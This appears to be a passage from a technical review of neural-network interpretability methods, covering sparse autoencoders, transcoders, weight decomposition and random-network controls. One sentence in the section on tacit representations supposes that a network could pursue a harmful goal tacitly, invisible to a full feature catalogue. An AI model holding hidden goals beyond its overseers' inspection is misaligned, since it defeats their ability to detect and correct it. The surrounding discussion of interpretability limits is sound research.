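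The method can also miss information that the model uses, because it has directions only for single words or pieces of words. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no number appeared among the active word directions, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. The model was using the length in a form that these directions did not capture. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65.

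## Evidence from unsupervised decomposition: directions found in activations

A probe can only find a property that a researcher thought to look for. Unsupervised decomposition searches unlabelled activations for a set of directions that describes them compactly. The researcher then has to work out what, if anything, each direction stands for.

### Why researchers look for directions

Single units, such as neuron 221 in BERT, are often hard to label. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many of the variables they compute with as directions in activation space. A variable's value is how far the activation vector extends in that variable's direction. Each unit is the direction along one axis of the space. If the directions for "dog" and "contract law" both lean partly along the same axis, that unit will respond to both dogs and contracts.

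A network may also use more directions than the space has dimensions, a possibility known as superposition. Suppose a layer with two units uses three directions, 120 degrees apart, for features A, B and C:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can read A by multiplying the activations by A's coordinates and adding the products. If only A is present, the result is 1, while the same calculation for B or C gives −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these errors. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the correct two features appear at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

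*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders as a proposed solution to this problem. If only a few features are present at a time, a method that reconstructs each activation vector from as few directions as possible might recover those features.

### The sparse autoencoder's objective

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations, here with a ReLU:

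f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector from the larger network, and f is a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction, or dictionary entry, and f specifies how much of each entry to add up to obtain x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the average of

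‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the amounts in f, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could mix hundreds of entries to rebuild each vector. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the penalty makes entries compete, because using an entry lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of every entry at 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the entries longer and the amounts smaller.

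The penalty also makes reconstructions too short. If one entry points exactly along an activation vector of length 10 and has coefficient f, the cost is (10 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 10 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the reconstruction has length 9.

This objective rewards a concise description of the activations, regardless of how the larger network's later layers use them or how they affect its output.

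### From a dictionary entry to a named feature

To get from activations to named features in GPT-2, Braun and colleagues ran 400,000 pieces of text through the model, recorded vectors of 768 activations at one layer, and trained autoencoders with 46,080 entries. In one standard autoencoder for layer 6, about 26,000 entries remained in use, and an average of 69 were active for each token.

To label an entry, they gave a language model five texts on which the entry was most active and asked for an explanation of its activity. A second model used the explanation to predict how active the entry would be on other texts that strongly activated it. They scored the entry's interpretability by the accuracy of these predictions.

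All of these steps concern statistical regularities. A good score means that a description such as "active on Arabic text" predicts when the entry is active. It is a further claim that the network represents Arabic with this direction. The autoencoder provides no evidence for that claim, because it was trained without reference to what later layers do. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls dictionary entries "candidate feature directions", much as Perkel and Bullock spoke of candidate codes. Support has to come from other sources, such as interventions on the entry or a comparison with dictionaries trained on random networks.

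### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued that more careful labels would not solve the problem, because decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations help to describe the statistical structure of the data at one layer, while features of the model are those the network uses in its computations. The two can differ because activations are transformed inputs, and the inputs contain many regularities that the network never learned to use.

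Suppose a network's activations are just two numbers, x and y, and its output is 3x + 2y. If y happens to equal x² in all the data, every activation vector lies on a curve. A dictionary could then have one entry for x and another for y, or it could have one entry for each point on the curve.

| Activations (x, y) | Direction of the entry for this point | Amount of that entry | Total amount with separate entries for x and y | Network's output |
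|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | 5 |
| (2, 4) | (1, 2) | 4.47 | 6 | 14 |
| (3, 9) | (1, 3) | 9.49 | 12 | 27 |

Both dictionaries can rebuild the three vectors exactly, but the one with an entry for each point scores better on the objective because it needs smaller amounts and only one active entry at a time. A researcher inspecting its entries would label them "position 1", "position 2" and "position 3" and might conclude that the network represents position on the curve. The labels would fit perfectly, even though the network never uses the relation between x and y.

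Even an intervention might not reveal the mistake. Replacing "position 1" with "position 2" changes the output from 5 to 14, as the label predicts, because this replaces (1, 1) with (2, 4). The data can't reveal the mistake either, since a network that ignored y and computed 3x + 2x² would give the same outputs.

An input off the curve can separate the two explanations. For (1, 5), the network outputs 3 + 10, or 13. If it had computed the position from x and used that in place of y, it would have output 3 + 2, or 5. The dictionary also fails on this input. Its three entries can get no closer to (1, 5) than (1.6, 4.8), for which the network would output 14.4.

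Such a test is easy here because we know the curve. In a language model, researchers don't know which regularities to break. An unnatural activation vector can also switch on pathways that the network doesn't normally use, as in the dormant activation example.

Chughtai and Bushnaq gave other examples. In one, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers might read colour and shape separately. But if "red" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, describing a red square with both takes a total activation of 2, while a single "red square" entry takes only 1.41, so the autoencoder will tend to learn the four combinations instead. A layer may also need ten units to approximate x² when later layers read only one direction in their activity. A dictionary trained on that layer alone can't separate this direction from the other nine, which are by-products.

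In GPT-2, Braun and colleagues found what looks like a real case of a dictionary tracking a quantity that hardly affects the model's predictions. At layer 10, 593 entries of a standard dictionary formed a cluster with no obvious theme. They all pointed partly away from the direction along which the activations varied most. When the researchers replaced the activity along that direction with its value from another text, at every position except the first, the model's predictions barely changed. Doing the same for any of the next 29 largest directions of variation had a greater effect. A dictionary trained partly on the model's output had only 2 entries in the cluster. The 593 entries may still have effects, since each also points in other directions.

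### Replies to the argument

Readers who replied to Chughtai and Bushnaq mostly accepted that such errors could occur but disputed how serious they were. Some thought researchers could identify the model's own features by changing each one and watching the output. Another asked how this test would distinguish a true feature from a direction close to it. The exchange of positions on the curve raises the same worry.

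Another reply was that a dictionary is useful as a translation. Someone who finds an entry for red squares has learned that the network registers red and square, even if it divides them differently. The objection to this was that the raw units also contain everything the network's features are made of. The purpose of decomposing the activations is to find the division the network uses.

This disagreement partly depends on what a dictionary is for. An engineer can use either division to check whether an input contains a red square, but to predict how a later layer will respond to an unfamiliar combination, such as a green square, they need the division that the layer uses.

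Several replies recommended training dictionaries based on how they affect the network's output. Chughtai and Bushnaq had already suggested this, as well as using activations from several layers or decomposing the weights. They doubted, however, that existing versions of these methods would handle all their examples. They also conceded that their argument does not prove activation-based methods hopeless.

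### Whether every ability has a feature

Even a method that found all the directions a network uses might miss much of what the network can do. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which he considered well supported, is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand, so a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

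Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, drew his main objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can represent something explicitly, with an item that stands for it, or tacitly, by being disposed to behave in the right way. A chess player probably represents the board explicitly, but something must act on that representation to choose a move. If every rule required an explicit item, applying the rules would require further items, and so on without end. At some point the system must follow a rule without an item that stands for it. A network's knowledge of how knights move could therefore consist of many small circuits that together produce legal moves, with no direction that stands for the rule.

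The Othello network fits this description fairly well. It has an explicit board state that researchers can edit, but it updates that state with many narrow rules rather than a general rule for trapping pieces.

Smith's other example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might prefer one move to another because positions 200 moves later looked better on average. The preference must appear somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may not. Goals might also be tacit. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, although nothing inside them represents that goal. If a network pursued a harmful goal tacitly, a researcher would not find it even by checking every entry in a complete catalogue.

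An explicit feature can also lack a label that makes sense to people. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A researcher would learn little from the texts that most activate such a feature, because its meaning depends on the computation it belongs to.

These arguments are about what is possible, and they don't identify a particular tacit ability in a language model. One reader pointed out that current methods can't distinguish a network without explicit features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith thought that dictionaries could find good examples of explicit representations, and he objected only to treating a catalogue of them as complete.

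### Dictionaries trained on the network's output

In what they called end-to-end training, Braun and colleagues changed the first term of the objective. They replaced x with its reconstruction x̂, ran the rest of the network and penalised differences between the resulting predictions and the original ones. They kept the penalty on amounts and left the network's own weights unchanged.

In the network that computes 3x + 2y, a dictionary trained this way needs only one entry, along the direction (3, 2). It would replace (2, 4) with about (3.23, 2.15), a poor copy that still gives the correct output of 14. It would also replace the off-curve input (1, 5) with (3, 2), which gives the correct output of 13, so the dictionary's description no longer includes the curve.

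At layer 6 of GPT-2, the researchers compared three dictionaries that reduced the quality of the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| What training tries to preserve | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

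The standard dictionary needed more than twice as many active entries as the second to preserve the predictions equally well, so many of its entries must have described things that mattered little to the output. It also tended to split features more finely, with separate entries for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", whereas the third dictionary's entries covered a broad range of contexts.

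But the network can reach the same output in a different way. With the second dictionary inserted, later layers' activations differed greatly from the originals. Retraining this dictionary from a different random start also produced quite different entries, which means that many sets of directions can preserve the same predictions. The third dictionary was meant to address this. Its effect on later layers was close to that of the standard dictionary, and its entries were similar from one run to the next.

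End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained a comparable benefit by training an ordinary autoencoder first and adding the model's output to the objective only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20 to 50 per cent of the gap between the model's predictions with and without the autoencoder. But on SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, some scores rose and others fell. An autoencoder can therefore preserve more of the model's output without getting better at the other things researchers want from it.

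### Imitating a step of the computation

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, which model what a layer does rather than rebuilding the activations at one point. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output through a sparse dictionary. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a variant called the skip transcoder gave a better trade-off than sparse autoencoders between interpretable features and lost performance.

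A transcoder can still predict a layer's output using a different computation from the layer's own, a risk that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits to a discussion by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of x, but the data contain only the inputs −3, 0 and 3. A transcoder could have one entry that is active only when x is above 2.9 and contributes 30 × (x − 2.9), and a mirror-image entry for negative inputs. It would match the layer on all the data, but for an input of 3.1 it would output 6 instead of 3.1.

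One proposed remedy is to also compare derivatives, which measure how the output responds to slight changes in the input. At x = 3 the layer's derivative is 1 and the transcoder's is 30. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) made this comparison for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders matched the layers' derivatives less well than a small selection of the layers' own neurons did. Many transcoder features were close copies of single neurons, and these accounted for almost all of the match. The remaining features added little except in the last few layers. Researchers had turned to directions because neurons are hard to interpret, but in these transcoders the features that best matched the layers' derivatives were mostly copies of neurons.

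Researchers have built cross-layer transcoders to trace how features affect each other across a whole model. Each entry in a transcoder reads activity at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers analysing a particular prompt keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text, and correct the transcoder's errors at each layer. An accurate output is therefore weak evidence that the features explain the computation, because part of the accuracy comes from the original model.

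Being able to write to all later layers also lets the transcoder skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tested this in a small logical network with known workings. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of one-step rules, and commonly used sparsity penalties favoured this replacement. If this happened with the question about the animal that spins webs, the diagram might connect "spins webs" directly to "8" and leave out the spider. For real language models, the paper offers only preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can imply very different circuits for the same behaviour.

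Circuits made from dictionary entries can also omit much of the computation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21. A score of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means it contributes nothing.

### Decomposing the weights

The network that computes 3x + 2y has weights 3 and 2. Unlike its activations, these weights don't reflect the curve. Parameter decomposition therefore splits up a network's weights and looks for parts that the network uses together.

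Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered known mechanisms in toy models in this way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads the activity along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

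A second network learns to predict which parts matter at each position in a text. The method then removes the other parts, fully or partly and in many combinations, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. Some combinations are random, and an automatic search picks others to change the output as much as possible.

Removing all the unimportant parts together would be too weak a test, because a lookup table could pass it. Suppose someone split the weights (3, 2) into a remainder and one part for each point on the curve: (5, 0) for the input (1, 1), (7, 0) for (2, 4) and (9, 0) for (3, 9). Each part alone produces the right output for its own input, which is 5, 14 or 27. But the split fails the stricter test, in which some unimportant parts stay on. If the first part stays on when the input is (2, 4), the output becomes 10 + 14, or 24, instead of 14.

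In the language model, about 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, whereas the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This stability is some evidence that the parts reflect the model's structure and not just how many parts were available.

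Attention heads in language models copy information from earlier positions in a text, and researchers usually study them one at a time. Using the decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues also found a single part, spread over several heads, that helps direct attention to recent words. Removing it greatly reduced the attention to those words, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect, which is evidence that the model uses this part for that purpose.

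However, the parts marked as important do not reproduce the model fully. With only those parts, its predictions were about as good as the original model's after 12 per cent of its training. A larger problem is that some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are very important. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the difference from the original output was 0.83 by a standard measure, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition could be much more robust, though they do not aim for complete robustness, because an intensive search can also exploit noise in circuits that hardly matter otherwise.

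They also tested their understanding by editing the model. One part was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and they rewrote its output direction so that the model would predict the letter "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example.

Parameter decomposition relies centrally on the effect of removing a part to find that part, so it comes closer than a standard sparse autoencoder to showing that the network uses what it finds. But what a part is about can't be learned from the weights alone. One reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that someone could know every weight of a network that separates A from B and still not know what A and B are. To name their parts, Bushnaq and colleagues also had to look at the texts on which each part mattered,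 and they relied partly on automatic labels. For two parts of an attention layer, the labels left out that both tend to be active just after the first token of a text, whatever the words there mean.

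## Evidence from controls: random networks and systems whose workings are known

Researchers who label part of a language model usually have no known answer to check the label against. They can instead test their method on a system whose workings are already known and see whether it identifies those workings correctly. They can also apply it to a system that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. If the results are much the same as those from a trained network, they are not evidence of what the trained network has learned.

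### A microprocessor running video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two numbers. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors, or switches, while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In the simulation, they could record every transistor and remove any one of them.

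Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors had strong tuning curves, some with a single peak. But the five they show have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game. For example, if one stage had a dark screen and also needed many additions, a transistor in the adding circuit would seem to be tuned to darkness.

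They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Some games start and others don't | 385 |

Some transistors in the last row were necessary for only one game, but each belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that many other programs could use. It would therefore be wrong to label one a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though Donkey Kong does fail without it.

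Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region improves predictions of activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoding circuit that work independently.

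Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some patterns followed the clock that keeps the chip's operations in step, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The activity therefore encodes these signals in the technical sense, and the chip uses them. But someone who knew only this would have little idea how the processor runs a program.

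The comparison with brains has limits, which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and a small team designed the chip over a few years, while brains evolved. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a game, which uses many of its functions at once. The tuning curves were also weaker evidence than those from a good experiment on vision, because a pixel's brightness is part of the game's output and nobody varied it independently of everything else. The study is a better argument against careless use of these methods than against the methods themselves.

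### Networks trained to compute known functions

A trained network can also serve as a known system if the researcher chooses what it has to compute. Andrew Lampinen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains what the results mean for neuroscience.

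In one experiment, a small network learned to report two features of a string of zeros and ones. A weighted sum of the inputs could detect the easy feature, but the hard one required a highly nonlinear computation. The network reported both correctly on every new example, and it computed each answer from a weighted sum of the activations in its last layer before the output. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50 per cent of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

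This matters because many methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activity varies most. In this network, the largest components clearly separated the inputs by the easy feature but barely separated them by the hard one.

The bias can also distort comparisons between systems. Representational similarity analysis measures how much a system's activity differs between each pair of inputs, then checks whether the pairs that differ most in one system also differ most in another. Suppose a network has two units. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. A later layer can read both features perfectly from the signs, but the first unit accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

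| How the two inputs differ | Distance in a network that computes both features | Distance in a network that computes only the easy one | Distance in a network that computes only the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hard feature only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both features | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

The distances in the first network correlate at 0.998 with those in the second and at −0.44 with those in the third. A researcher would conclude that the first network does the same thing as the second and something quite different from the third, although the first network computes everything that the other two do.

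Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Networks trained on several hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained on several easy features, even though the hard-feature networks had all learned exactly the same tasks.

They identified two main causes. One is that networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of A and B is present, it could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and combine them, or it could compute "at least one" and "both" and subtract. Different networks may use different intermediate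 steps, and one network may use several at once, which spreads the activity over many directions.

This second cause affects a common standard in neuroscience. Researchers often judge a model of the brain by whether it predicts one person's brain activity as well as another person's activity does, and they treat whatever people don't share as noise. But two people might compute the same thing in formats that don't predict each other, and a model could then meet the standard while missing part of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim to know whether brains have biases like those of their networks.

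Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version, we encrypt a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. If a computer multiplies 8 by 31 and keeps the remainder again, it gets 17, which is the encrypted form of 8. It has multiplied 2 by 4 without handling either number in readable form. With much larger numbers and a better scheme, an observer without the key could record every step and still be unable to tell which numbers the computer was multiplying.

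An analysis can find a property that the system didn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks on versions of a task that either did or didn't require a particular grammatical property, such as tense or whether the subject was singular. The networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so they couldn't have inherited the property from vectors trained on other text. Probes recovered the property about equally well whether or not the task required it. We therefore can't tell from a probe's success what a network learned a property for, or whether it needed the property.

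### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In the best-known control without any learning, Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in its brain whose signal was significantly related to the task.

The mistake was statistical. Suppose a scan has 10,000 voxels, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing active by luck. About ten will appear active even if the brain is doing nothing. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 10,000 gives 0.000005. If a voxel is accepted only when the probability of a signal that strong arising by luck is below this threshold, the chance of even one false positive is at most 5 per cent.

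In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged each sentence's activation vectors. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance for sentences it hadn't trained on.

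The comparison with the salmon is apt in one respect, since nobody should conclude from the probe that a random network understands film reviews. But the salmon's active voxels appeared by chance, and a second scan would probably have picked out different ones, whereas a probe that works on new sentences has found a real correspondence between the activations and the sentiment of the reviews. A random BERT therefore encodes sentiment in the technical sense. It would be a mistake to credit the network's training or computation with information that was already in the words. Méloux and colleagues recognise that a stricter threshold is not enough to prevent this mistake.

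### What a random network preserves

Finding decodable information in a random network is unsurprising. Even with random weights, a language model gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector, or embedding, every time it occurs. The average vector for a review therefore depends on its words, and a probe can learn which directions are associated with words that are common in bad reviews. Random layers change these vectors but don't necessarily remove the differences between them.

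They can also preserve the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Suppose each input x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, which we can write as x = Dz. The columns of D are the directions, and z is a list of amounts that are mostly zero. If a layer multiplies x by any matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse amounts z are the same. An autoencoder trained on Wx could therefore find directions that are active in the same contexts as the original ones. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so this is only part of the explanation.

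Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, suggest this as one reason for a result that surprised many users of these autoencoders. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored 100 randomly chosen entries from each autoencoder much as Braun and colleagues did for GPT-2, by testing how well automatic descriptions predicted which words activated an entry.

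| Version of the language model | What it has in common with the trained model |
|---|---|
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The learned vector for each word |
| Random weights and embeddings | The architecture and the typical size of the weights |
| Weights as they were before training | The architecture |
| Trained weights, with a new random vector every time a word occurs | The learned weights, but no stable vector for any word |

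In the largest model, scores for the first three versions overlapped with those for the trained model. The last version scored close to chance, even though it was the only one with a full set of learned layers. High scores therefore seem to depend more on words having consistent vectors than on anything the layers have learned. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. This fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

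Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differed in how many different words activate an entry, which they measured as entropy. An entry that is active only on the word "the" has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. The random models' entries were easy to describe partly because many detected only one word or a few.

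The researchers conclude that an average interpretability score can't establish that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more. They also note that language may be a special case. Chess positions have less of this sparse structure, and in another study autoencoders extracted far more meaningful features from trained chess models than from random ones.

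Random layers may add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks, and autoencoders could often reconstruct the outputs with fewer active entries than they needed for the inputs. They left open how much this explains the results for whole language models.

### Place cells in networks that never navigate

The same argument applies to the cells in the rat brain that respond to the animal's position and surroundings. Besides place cells, these include head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way, and border cells, which fire near walls. Many researchers take these cells to be the basis of an internal map. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love asked whether such cells could also appear in a system with no need for a map.

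Researchers built a virtual laboratory and took pictures from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. They fed the pictures to several image classifiers trained only to name objects, and to versions of the same networks with random weights. They fitted weighted sums of the activations to predict the position, the direction and the distance to the nearest wall. Even when fitted on pictures from only 30 per cent of the positions, the weighted sums gave predictions much better than chance for the other positions. The random networks also did well, though the trained version of the classifier they studied most closely did better than its random counterpart.

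Many individual units, including some in the random networks, also met the usual criteria for place, head-direction or border cells. Because the view changes gradually as a camera moves, a unit that responds to a dark vertical edge on the left of the picture will be active in one part of the room and silent in another, so its map will look like that of a place cell.

The researchers then removed the most place-like units and refitted the weights. The predictions hardly got worse, and removing the same number of random units had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights made the predictions worse, but position could still be decoded. The researchers concluded that place-like units have no special role and that neuroscientists should stop cataloguing such cell types.

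The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews. One reviewer accepted the networks as a null hypothesis but pointed out that Luo and colleagues had not compared their units with neural recordings. To conclude that the brain's cells are nothing special, they would have to show that the cells are no better tuned than the units. The reviewer also thought that the units looked different from real cells. When experimenters move a landmark, a rat's head-direction cells all shift together, including those for directions in which the landmark is out of sight. Independent detectors of visual features would not do this. Another reviewer noted that several of these cell types persist in the dark, where a network that works only from pictures would have no input.

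Luo and colleagues replied that they had proposed the networks not as a model of the brain but as null models, against which researchers should test claims about special cells. That is a reasonable use of them, and the experiment shows that meeting the usual criteria is weak evidence that a cell contributes to navigation. The claim that such cells are superfluous needs more support, because removing units from a decoder only shows what an observer can do without them, and no animal or network had to navigate in the experiment. The reviewers also pointed to experiments in which changing the activity of place cells in animals affected behaviour. Such evidence could show a role in navigation.

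### What to compare with a trained network

If random networks preserve much of their input, a probe's accuracy on a trained network is partly due to the input. The useful quantity is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on random ones. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The estimated p-value, which indicates how easily randomised networks could produce such a score, is

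p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who tests each of BERT's 12 layers and corrects for multiple tests as the salmon study recommends would need at least 239 random networks to find anything significant.

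Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 20 random networks each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. For the latitude and longitude of places, they used a Pythia model and randomised everything except the embeddings. A probe could get some geography from the embeddings alone, but by the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomised ones, so its later layers had learned something that makes location easier to read.

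The choice of what to randomise determines what the test can show. Méloux and colleagues suggest shuffling the labels, rotating the activations or replacing the weights. The place-name experiment adds a fourth option.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a higher score on the original suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | The activations | The activity corresponds to the property |
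| The axes, by rotating all the activation vectors | The distances between vectors | Individual units have a special role |
| All the weights | The architecture and the inputs | Training made the property easier to read |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The architecture, the inputs and the learned word vectors | Training of the later layers made the property easier to read |

A random BERT can pass the test in the first row because its activations do correspond to sentiment. The rotation is useful for testing claims about single units, but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate too. It resembles the comparison between BERT's neurons and random directions that undermined the label for neuron 221.

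A property might also be no easier to read from a trained network than from a random one, even though the trained network uses it all the time. For example, a language model could hardly predict the next word without word identity, but a random network passes word identity on almost intact, so training may have little to improve. The results of Ravichander and colleagues also suggest that a network may not use a property even if training makes it easier to read.

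Méloux and colleagues call success against random networks a very low bar. They see a deeper problem in the fact that several incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well. For instance, if a network can produce an answer by either of two routes, a circuit containing either route alone will pass the usual tests. They therefore want researchers to test an explanation against rival accounts of the computation as well as against random weights, and to report how uncertain the explanation is, much as clinical trials report confidence intervals.

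### Random dictionaries for trained networks

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on random networks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained networks and made part of the autoencoder random. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, using dictionaries of 73,728 entries, and compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. In the first, the entries' directions stayed at random values, and the autoencoder learned only when to use each entry. In the second, a random direction determined which contexts activated an entry most, and the autoencoder learned the activation threshold and what the entry adds to the reconstruction. In the third, the entries' directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

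| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with individual entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last test is an intervention, but even a partly random dictionary with tens of thousands of entries may well contain some combination that moves the activations in the desired direction.

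The third kind of autoencoder is only partly random. An entry of length 1 can consist of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it, so it can have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature in the network. Two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers report that this version lost only about 6 per cent in reconstruction compared with fully trained autoencoders, but some of that success may come from real features that it partly learned, so the two versions with completely fixed random parts are cleaner controls.

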